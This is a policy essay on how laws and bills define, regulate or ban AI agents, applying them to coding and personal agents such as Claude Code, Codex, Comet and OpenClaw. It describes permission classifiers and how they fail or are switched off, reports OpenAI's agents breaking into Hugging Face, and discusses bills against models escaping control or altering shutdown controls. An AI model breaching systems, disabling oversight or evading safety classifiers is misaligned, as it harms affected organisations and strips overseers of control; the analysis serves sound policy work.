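The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved exclusively for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. They do not specify which decisions belong in each class. Geopolitechs lists some that regulators may have to classify, such as making payments, deleting files, emailing customers and approving loans. A later rule could require the user's authorisation for every payment above a fixed sum, and an inspector could use bank records to check compliance.

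The user also keeps the "ultimate decision-making authority" over what the agent does autonomously. This requirement is hard to apply to a payment that has already left the bank. Perhaps the user only needs to be able to change the agent's permissions beforehand, but then the third class gives the agent more authority than the wording suggests.

In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses of agents to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, they will rely mostly on companies to assess themselves.

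California has put the idea of a reserved decision into binding law. Its "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. Employers who rely primarily on such a system must have a person review the decision, notify the worker and give access to the data (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026) but signed this one (Hale, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 1 October 2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Allwork.Space, a site about the workplace.

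This prohibits delegating a decision rather than a kind of machine, so an employer may own any system it likes. The nightly script is unaffected unless the shop has it send written warnings to slow staff. A manager who asks the chatbot whether to fire somebody and simply does what it recommends could break the law, even though the chatbot has almost no autonomy.

The second rule also partly addresses the problem of nominal approvers. If the law covered only sole reliance on the system, a manager could satisfy it by signing a stack of dismissals unread. Under the final version, the manager's employer would still be relying primarily on the system and would owe the worker a review. Courts will have to decide how careful that review must be.

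### Lists and registers of agents

American legislators have also proposed rules for finding out which agents exist. In June 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer offered an amendment that defined an agent in two parts but left the word "autonomously" undefined. In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and blocking agents on an organisation's network.

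The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) does not define an agent, so it does not show whether the bill keeps the June wording. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that organisations would keep a continuous inventory of "all AI agents". NIST would have a year to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

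A company compiling the inventory would soon ask whether to include the nightly script. Including it is safest, because listing it takes a few minutes, and if it were left out, everyone might forget that it still holds a password to the customer database. For a security inventory, a definition that is too broad works better than one that is too narrow.

Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act* defines an agent very broadly. His office's one-page outline of the bill describes an agent as a system that senses its surroundings, acts "autonomously or according to preestablished rules or objectives", and pursues a set goal with "minimal human oversight". The phrase "or according to preestablished rules" includes most systems that "autonomously" alone might have excluded. A thermostat arguably fits, because it senses the temperature and follows a rule to reach the setting a person chose.

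Warner's bill would require agents to be loyal to their users and protect their data, and in return would require large online platforms to give agents secure access. Developers would therefore want their products to count as agents, but a loose definition might force platforms to admit any script that claimed to act for a customer. The outline addresses this with a Federal Trade Commission register of trusted agents, so access would not depend on the definition alone. Axios reported in September that Warner had introduced an agent bill, possibly a later version of this proposal, under which the Commission would create independent bodies to vet vendors.

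### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The bills that would prohibit AI systems mostly avoid the word "agent". The closest description of one is in S. 2938, a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that has been in a Senate committee since 29 September 2025. Legisletter's *S. 2938* paraphrases the bill's definition of "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work on its own for long stretches in open-ended settings, do at least as well as people at most kinds of thinking, and perhaps alter itself to escape human control. This definition combines autonomy, persistence and scope with a high level of ability, much as Aguirre does.

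S. 2938 directs the Department of Energy to assess the danger of systems that fit this description, but it does not ban them. It prohibits deploying any AI trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the developer takes part in the department's testing programme. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Like Aguirre, the senators used a detailed definition to explain their concern and a count of operations to enforce the law. Their threshold is a tenth of Aguirre's and ten times the 10<sup>25</sup> operations at which, as Nannini and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models.

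The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would ban AI systems based on their capabilities. Its one-page summary defines a prohibited system as one that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

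The test in Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill is capability, regardless of autonomy. A weak model that runs unattended for a year would be legal, while a chatbot that answers once would be illegal if the model behind it were good enough. Whether any current model is good enough depends partly on whether the definition requires a system to match human cognitive ability or exceed it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), from a news agency that received the bill before its release, reports the word as "exceeds", with no mention of matching. If the word were "match", a prosecutor could already cite GPT-6 Astra's success on programming tasks that take people a week, though the defence could cite Hong's tests of real work, in which no model met the standard for an employee. The prosecutor's case would be much weaker under "exceeds". Neither version,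 as reported, specifies whether the comparison is with a typical adult or with the best expert in each field.

The phrase "can easily be modified" is useful because, without it, a developer could sell a prohibited system with one function switched off and publish instructions for switching it back on. Courts applying a similar test in American firearms law look at the time, skill and equipment needed to restore a machine gun.

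Software is harder to judge because the answer can change after the sale. Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot with no tools, and a year later a stranger publishes a hundred-line scaffold that puts the same model over the threshold. The product can now "easily be modified", even though the company has changed nothing. A drafter could reduce the uncertainty by setting a budget for the modification, such as 100 hours of a skilled programmer's time and $10,000 of computing, and by counting only techniques known on the day of release. The second condition would protect honest developers, but it would leave a dangerous model on sale even after someone found a new technique for modifying it.

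Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. Almost any chatbot can deceive people if a user asks it to write a convincing lie. An OpenClaw agent can rewrite the text files that hold its memory, which arguably changes how it functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, so he presumably intends a narrower meaning, which the statute would have to state.

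Representative Brad Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June 2026, has even looser wording. It would extend a term in a House bill to any AI process that "may possess" one or more "indicator properties" of self-awareness or ambition. One indicator of self-awareness is the ability to keep and use an internal model of itself over time, so a robot vacuum cleaner that tracks its own position and battery might qualify.

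### Bans on self-improvement

Other bills would prohibit certain AI behaviors. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve, meaning they improve themselves and use the improved version to make further improvements. It would also ban models that independently change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported on 29 September that Khanna planned to introduce the bill and had shared a summary with CNBC.

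The part about shutdown controls is fairly precise, since an inspector can compare the controls before and after a run. Self-improvement is much harder to define. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* notes that the largest AI companies increasingly use their own systems to write code, run experiments and drive research. If one model writes most of the training code for its successor and an engineer approves it, a prosecutor could call this self-improvement, and the company could call it an engineer using a tool. A spam filter that retrains itself every night on the messages people mark as junk also improves itself repeatedly. Khanna is clearly not targeting spam filters, since his agency would focus on the models of four large companies, but the ban needs the same limit.

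Whitesides and Pat Harrigan would only have the government monitor how capable the most advanced systems are becoming at AI research. Their bill also has to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, but the blurred line matters less there because officials who mistake one for the other would only waste a little effort.

On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit the computing resources that developers of the most advanced AI can spend on recursive self-improvement. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that these companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between safety research and advancing their models, and that independent evaluators would verify the reports. According to Focal News' *California Bill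 Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill covers the five fastest-moving companies, and the state's emergency office would adjust the caps every quarter.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these caps "speed limits", a comparison that only partly fits. Computing is easy to measure, like speed, but the evaluators would first have to decide how much of it goes to self-improvement. A company can say it trained a better coding model for its customers, and then use that model to develop the next one. The quarterly adjustment at least addresses one weakness of fixed computation limits, which become less effective as algorithms improve.

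KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a legislative package introduced the same day that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Another bill would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*. Legislators will begin serious work on these proposals in January 2027. The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends that month, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

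### What breadth costs

The table applies the main texts to the two test products. The entries for bills are based on the sponsors' summaries and news reports, so they could change with the final wording.

| Text | Effect and status | Criterion | Nightly script | One-answer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SIGN Act | Regulates; in force | No person reviews the action | Covered | Probably covered |
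| EU AI Act | Mainly regulates; in force, in stages | Inference, then use | Covered | Covered |
| China's Opinions | Regulates; policy guidance | Five functions | Probably not | Not covered |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Regulates; introduced | Not given in the sponsor's release | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI AGENT Act | Regulates; draft | Acts toward a goal with little oversight | Probably covered | Arguable |
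| No Robo Bosses Act | Prohibits a delegated decision; from July 2027 | Employer's reliance on the system | Only if it disciplines staff | Only if an employer relies on it to discipline staff |
| S. 2938 | Prohibits untested deployment; in committee | Computation used in training | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibits; unveiled | Capability | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
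| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibits for a time; announced | Self-improvement and changes to controls | Not covered | Not covered |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Caps an activity; introduced | Computation spent on self-improvement | Not covered | Not covered |

None of the bills that would prohibit AI systems uses autonomy as its main test. Laws and bills that regulate AI use it freely, in phrases such as "varying levels of autonomy" and "minimal human oversight", which cover a great many ordinary programs. Their drafters could use broad wording because covering a program by mistake does little harm. If the Stop Rogue AI Act accidentally covered a shop's nightly script, the shop would only have to add a line to a list, whereas a criminal ban that used Warner's definition could send the shopkeeper to prison for using software to answer complaints.

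Prosecutors would probably not bother with a shop that fell under a broad ban. But a bank's lawyers would not let it run a useful system on that assumption, and a small developer may have no lawyer to ask. A broad, loosely worded ban could also fail in court against the system it was written to stop. American judges may strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and they traditionally resolve real doubt about its meaning in the defendant's favour.

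Some bills address a broad concern without creating a broad crime. Becker's bill limits who has to comply, so a vague term affects only five companies, all with large legal departments. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that, according to Axios, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models that the department considers too dangerous. "Too dangerous" is a very loose standard, but a company that receives an order knows which model it covers. This approach depends on an official noticing the danger in time.

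Under Khanna's summary, an employee would commit a crime by disabling a kill switch, logging system or containment system, or by knowingly deploying an unauthorised model. A jury can decide whether an engineer disabled a logging system without deciding whether the model was an agent.

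## Where coding and computer-use agents on the market fall

Any prohibition would have to classify products already in daily use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documents the capabilities, controls and safety features of 30 highly agentic, widely used products. Four products show much of the range: the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the shopping assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, and the open-source personal agent OpenClaw.

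### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer types a request, such as "fix the login page", and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands until it finishes. It can start subagents for parts of the job, and a scheduled task can start a session in Anthropic's cloud.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out when Claude Code must ask the user for approval. In manual mode, it asks before most edits, commands and uses of the network. In auto mode, now the default in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. The classifier does not review most file reads or most edits in the project folder. It blocks many risky actions, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and releases to live systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to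 asking the user. If it is running without a user, it skips the blocked action and keeps working.

One of the classifier's rules stops the agent from launching an autonomous agent loop "without human approval or a sandbox". A sandbox is a computer-enforced limit on what a program can reach. Anthropic has in effect written a small private ban on autonomous agents. The rule binds only the agent, though, and a user can turn off all permission checks by adding one option to the command that starts Claude Code.

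OpenAI's Codex runs on the programmer's own computer or in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes a loop in which the software calls the model, performs the actions it outputs, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. If the law defined agents by their architecture, a prosecutor could use the manual alone to prove that Codex runs such a loop. The manual also lists features for running several agents at once.

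Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual default lets the agent change files only in the project folder and blocks network access for its commands. The agent works freely within those limits and asks before going beyond them. The user can send these requests to a reviewing agent instead, or tell Codex never to ask, which leaves the sandbox in place. Another setting, nicknamed "yolo", removes both the sandbox and the approvals, and OpenAI advises against it.

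Users can also schedule Codex tasks. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, these run unattended and use the "never ask" setting wherever the user's organisation allows it. Some start afresh each time, while others return to the same conversation, every few minutes if the user wishes. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Automations as Lightweight CI*, describes a command that gives Codex a goal to pursue across sessions until it finishes, gets stuck or uses up its budget. OpenAI's training slides, *Codex 301 Advanced Features and Automations*, describe a 25-hour run that produced 45,000 lines of code.

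### Comet and OpenClaw

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an assistant that can use websites for its owner. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to a federal court's account quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that the assistant browses and buys through customers' password-protected accounts, at their direction.

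OpenClaw takes requests through chat programs such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *OpenClaw Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) describes an agent with access to the machine it runs on, which can read files, run commands, use a browser and send messages. A program called the gateway runs continuously and coordinates these activities. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* explains that the gateway saves scheduled jobs to disk, so they survive a restart, and starts the agent when one is due. If a recurring job fails because of a network fault, the gateway retries it after a delay. The agent can also create jobs by calling a tool, so one run can schedule the next.

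OpenClaw's *Quick decision guide* describes an optional feature that infers from ordinary conversation that a follow-up is due, and the agent then checks in later without an explicit request. These follow-ups are short-lived, but they come closer to an agent finding its own tasks than anything described in the documentation for Claude Code or Codex.

### How long they run and who checks

The best public data on running times come from Anthropic. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through the company's public API. At the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, the time Claude Code worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy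 than people gave them.

Newer users approve all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users do so more often, but they also interrupt the agent more, so they seem to be replacing step-by-step approval with general supervision. Anthropic reports that among its own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

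One company's data cannot show how people use Codex or OpenClaw. The data also measure how long the agent worked without stopping, not whether anyone was watching, and a programmer may well have watched for all 45 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing these times with METR's time horizons, which measure how hard a task is for people. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but only interactive ones, so it leaves out scheduled runs, which matter most to a limit on unattended hours.

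Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures on approvals. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These figures are from before auto mode became the default, so the share of sessions that begin this way has probably changed.

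Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

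The result supports the worry about approvers who never really consider a request. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the comparison, and the testers' own work was not at stake. People guarding their own code would presumably do better, though it is hard to guess by how much. The classifier is also weaker against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it against such attacks, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

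### Five bans applied to five products

Suppose five countries each ban agents in a different way:

- The first forbids an AI system to run unattended for more than 24 hours.
- The second forbids any system that combines a loop, tools that can change outside systems, and lasting memory.
- The third forbids systems with a 50% time horizon above eight hours.
- The fourth forbids Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user only observes.
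- The fifth forbids any AI that acts "autonomously", the word that Gottheimer's June amendment left undefined. Gottheimer's later bill would only set standards, so this is a harsher use of the word than he proposed.

The table gives the likely verdicts on the four products and on a plain chatbot that can search the web.

| Product | Over 24 hours unattended | Loop, tools and memory | Horizon above eight hours | Level 5 | Acts "autonomously" |
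|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Allowed, except very long runs | Banned | Banned with the strongest models | Allowed, at Level 4 | Probably banned |
| Codex, default settings | Allowed, except very long runs | Banned | Banned with the strongest models | Allowed, at Level 4 | Probably banned |
| Comet's Assistant | Allowed for ordinary errands | Banned if a shop's order history counts as memory | Depends on the model | Depends on whether it asks before paying | Arguable |
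| OpenClaw | Banned if the gateway's hours count | Banned | Depends on the model the owner picks | Banned for jobs that nobody approves | Probably banned |
| Chatbot with search | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if the regulator tests a strong model in a good scaffold | Allowed, at Level 1 | Probably allowed |

The two coding agents pass the first test because they rarely run for long, but fail the second because they always run in a loop. Using Codex for five minutes to fix a spelling mistake would break the second country's law, while the first country's law would allow a 23-hour run.

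OpenClaw's result in the first column depends on whether the inspector times the gateway or each job. The gateway may run for months, but a morning job that summarises the news takes a couple of minutes. If the time limit applies to each job, OpenClaw is legal, and so is a Codex task that runs every few minutes for a year. If it applies to the gateway, an owner also breaks the law when their agent does nothing all week but wait for a message.

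The chatbot is legal nearly everywhere. It probably runs in a loop, since it may search, read a page and search again, but it cannot change anything outside itself. The third country's law could still ban it, as it could ban the translation page, because of what its model could do in another product.

Claude Code reaches Level 4 in auto mode because it contacts the user mainly when the classifier keeps blocking it. The classifier, another AI model, gives most of the approvals. Since an AI system can count as the "user" on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent stays at Level 4 even if it never contacts a person. The classifier does exercise some control, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, include a refusal. A statute that required human approval would still move many auto-mode sessions to Level 5.

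"Autonomously" has at least two ordinary meanings. If it means that nobody approves each step, it covers OpenClaw, both coding agents and probably Comet. If it means that nobody asked for the work, it covers little besides OpenClaw's inferred follow-ups. Scheduled jobs fall between the two, because somebody asked for them, but perhaps months ago.

### One change of setting

The verdicts apply to a product in a particular configuration, and one small change can reverse them. Without changing the installed program or the model, a Claude Code user can lower the autonomy level by pressing two keys to switch from auto mode to manual mode, or raise it to Level 5 by starting the program with permission checks off.

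A Codex user may cross the line without noticing. A programmer might ask for a summary of the week's changes, then schedule the same task for every Monday. Scheduled tasks normally use the "never ask" setting, so the agent goes from Level 4 to Level 5 even though the programmer only chose a time. The sandbox still confines the agent, and a task that only reads files is about as harmless as before, but Feng and colleagues' scale does not measure confinement or harm.

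OpenClaw can cross the capability line when its owner changes the setting that selects the model for a job. Replacing an old model with one of the strongest makes a permitted system prohibited, even though its tools, memory and schedule stay the same. The chatbot crosses the architectural line when its user turns on memory and connects an email account.

Banning products would therefore miss many violations, and banning configurations would turn customers into offenders. A legislature could instead require makers to remove the forbidden settings. That might work for closed-source products, but anyone can restore a setting in open-source software such as OpenClaw and the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own computer.

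### Amazon's case against Perplexity

If a customer and a maker both contribute to what an agent does, a court has to decide whose act it was. An American appeals court faced this question in 2026, in a dispute over Perplexity's browser, Comet. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

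The district court sided with Amazon at first. On 9 March 2026 it granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against Perplexity while the case continued. Cooley explains that the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that permission from Amazon's customers did not change this.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the order. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central finding that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or company. They held that the users accessed Amazon through their own computers, and that Perplexity probably did not access it at all. They also relied on the tradition of resolving doubt about criminal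 laws in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's theory could have made ordinary people criminals for using an agent.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the appeals court sent it back to the district court.

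The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this law and to the facts of this case. They expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as a claim for damages. In a footnote, they added that Amazon may still restrict its customers through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that a company that does more to help its users might at some point become the legally relevant actor, though the court did not define that point.

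The emphasis on users' own computers may matter a great deal for other agents. Codex can run in containers that OpenAI manages, and Claude Code can run in Anthropic's cloud. If such an agent opened a shop's website, the connection would come from the maker's machines, and the reasoning that protected Perplexity would be weaker. For the same errand, the law could then treat either the user or the maker as the one acting, depending on where the software runs.

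A prohibition that copied the word "whoever" and forbade autonomous action might therefore apply to the customer. To reach developers, a drafter should name them and state what they must not do, such as selling a system with a given setting. A legislature could still do this, because the ruling interprets one statute and sets no general rule about agents.

### What each ban would remove

A 24-hour limit would affect very little current use. In early 2026, about one Claude Code run in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Runs have probably grown longer since, and the vehicle company Nuro uses Claude Code for research that continues overnight, but overnight jobs would still fit within the limit. It would mainly rule out multi-day projects, which a developer could often split into shorter runs, and always-on personal agents, if the hours their gateway runs count toward the limit.

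The architectural ban would remove all four agents from the market, or three if Comet were exempted on the question of memory. It would be extremely unpopular. Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the product, and the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Programmers could go back to copying code from a chatbot by hand, but they would lose much of the speed they had gained.

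A capability ban set at eight hours would remove the strongest models but still allow agents that run on weaker ones. OpenClaw could still run overnight with full access to its owner's computer, though less competently. Chatbots might also lose their best models, depending on how the regulator tested them.

A ban on Level 5 would leave all four products on sale in some form. It would remove Claude Code's bypass mode, Codex's scheduled tasks in their usual configuration and the OpenClaw jobs that run without anyone's approval. Many customers would notice, since a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions used to start in bypass mode, but auto mode offers most of the same convenience.

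Extending the ban to Level 4 would be much more disruptive. Claude Code and Codex would have to stop and wait for a person far more often, and OpenAI argues that a team of agents cannot halt every few minutes for permission. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than those who do not, though this may be because the keenest programmers adopted it first. The ban might also reduce safety, because it would bring back manual approval, under which Anthropic's testers let through six of every seven dangerous commands.

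## Agents assembled from permitted models and services

A ban that took Claude Code and Codex off the market would still leave the components of such agents available. Chatbots and translation pages need the same models, and a programmer can write a basic scaffold in an afternoon. Anyone who combined the two would have an agent that no company had sold.

### A loop of a hundred lines

mini-SWE-agent is a free coding agent from researchers at Princeton and Stanford. It works in a loop:

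1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions and a description of the task.
2. The model returns text that contains a command for the computer.
3. The scaffold runs the command and records what the computer prints.
4. The scaffold adds the command and the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a command that ends the job, or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost.

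According to its page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, mini-swe-agent has about 100 lines of code for the agent itself, plus a little more to connect it to a model and a computer. The model's only tool is the command line, which is enough to edit files, install programs and contact websites. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) explains that only some errors end a run, so one bad command need not stop the agent. The agent's code works with practically any language model.

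The same researchers created SWE-bench, a test in which an AI repairs real faults in open-source software. When they released mini-SWE-agent in July 2025, it solved 65% of the 500 tasks in the "Verified" version. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 was solving 97% with mini-SWE-agent, at $1.29 a task, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. The loop is still about 100 lines long, so nearly all the improvement came from the models.

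Some of these scores are probably too high. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the published repair in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and removed the agents' internet access. Offline, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 22 of the 45 hardest tasks using mini-SWE-agent, compared with about 40 in Vals AI's run, though other settings may explain part of that gap. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 offline, so a hundred-line loop around a strong model is a capable agent even when it can't look up the answers.

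### What a better scaffold adds

In 2023 scaffolds seemed to matter more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed ways to improve a finished model, including tools, prompts and scaffolds. They put the improvements on one scale:

compute-equivalent gain = training computation a plain model would need to match the improved one ÷ training computation the improved model actually used.

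A scaffold that makes a model perform like one trained with ten times the computation has a gain of 10. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some above 20. One early agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on programming problems but cost about 80 times as much to run. The figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and a gain on one test may not carry over to others. Their point about cost has held up better. Extra training for these techniques typically took less than 1% of the original computation, so many people who could never afford to train a leading model could still improve one.

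Liu and Han measured what scaffolds (which they call "harnesses") add to recent models. They tested seven models in three scaffolds and, unlike most earlier researchers, repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching scaffolds changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. Across four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points on 445 repair tasks.

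The gap is wider when an agent has to write a whole program from scratch. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Model* that commercial-grade scaffolds added 7 to 9 points on this task, and that a light scaffold with five added components recovered most of the gain.

| Task and model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | Liu and Han |
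| Repairs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | 83.4% | Liu and Han |
| Repairs, Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | Liu and Han |
| Whole programs, Qwen3.7-Max | 42.9 | 52.3 | Hu and colleagues |
| Whole programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.1 | 52.8 | Hu and colleagues |

A poorly matched scaffold can still greatly reduce a model's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold made for coding and 34% in a general one. But somebody evading a ban would pick a scaffold that works, and good ones are free. Outlawing the elaborate commercial scaffolds would therefore lower an evader's results by a few points on hard projects and by almost nothing on routine repairs.

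Scaffolds also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that, in a test on banking conduct, one Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the scaffold included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy. Another model's accuracy hardly changed. A developer's safety tests in its own scaffold may therefore reveal little about how the model will behave in someone else's.

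### Who made it?

A programmer could download mini-SWE-agent, connect it to a company's model and tell it to keep improving a website until further notice. If the result is a prohibited agent, a court could treat the programmer, the developers of mini-SWE-agent or the model company as its maker.

The model's developer supplied nearly all the ability and probably trained the model to use tools, but it also sells the same model to translation websites. The scaffold's author wrote the loop that turned a text generator into an agent, then gave it away and never learned who used it. The user picked the goal, handed over the passwords and decided how long the agent would run. The user is the natural defendant because only the user knew all the facts that made the agent illegal.

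But users are also the hardest of the three to find and the least able to pay for serious damage. A company that hosts a model is much better placed to prevent that damage, because it can see the output of each command coming back as part of the next prompt, and it can close the account. A legislature could make it an offence for a user to assemble the agent, and separately punish a host that ignores clear signs of one. Punishing the scaffold's author would be hard to justify unless the author designed or advertised the scaffold for evading the law.

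### Models and systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act already divides responsibility along the supply chain. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates both the model and the resulting system. The model's provider has its own duties, as do the system's provider and the "deployer" who uses it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* likewise treats most agents as systems, because they combine a model with some kind of interface.

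The model's developer can still have legal duties. The Commission may consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when it decides whether the model poses "systemic risk", and providers of models that do must manage risks that include agentic use.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider. If a recruitment agency sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the agency takes over the provider's duties for that system from the chatbot's maker. The maker must still hand over documents and give technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its product into a high-risk system, which might take only one sentence in the terms of service.

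A ban on agents could adapt the EU rule so that whoever turns a permitted system into a prohibited agent becomes its provider. The current rule would not be enough, because it applies only when someone changes a system's purpose, and putting a coding chatbot in a loop need not do that.

The rules on modifying a *model* have even less effect on scaffolds. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a test that makes a modifier the provider of a new model if the modification takes a third of the computation used to train the original. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The most compute-intensive technique in Davidson and colleagues' survey took about 10% of the original training computation, and a scaffold requires no training, so nobody who builds an agent in the ways they describe would reach the threshold.

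Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give its provider the information and access needed to comply. Anyone who publishes tools or components under an open-source licence is exempt, unless the component is itself a general-purpose model. mini-SWE-agent's makers would therefore not need such an agreement with the recruitment agency.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access from model providers and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). When one company provides both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office also enforces the transparency rules and the list of prohibited practices. National authorities handle most other systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act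 rules and new transparency requirements*). The AI Office would therefore oversee OpenAI's own agent, while a Portuguese regulator would oversee an agent that a Portuguese firm built on OpenAI's model. The Portuguese regulator would have a harder time finding out how the model works.

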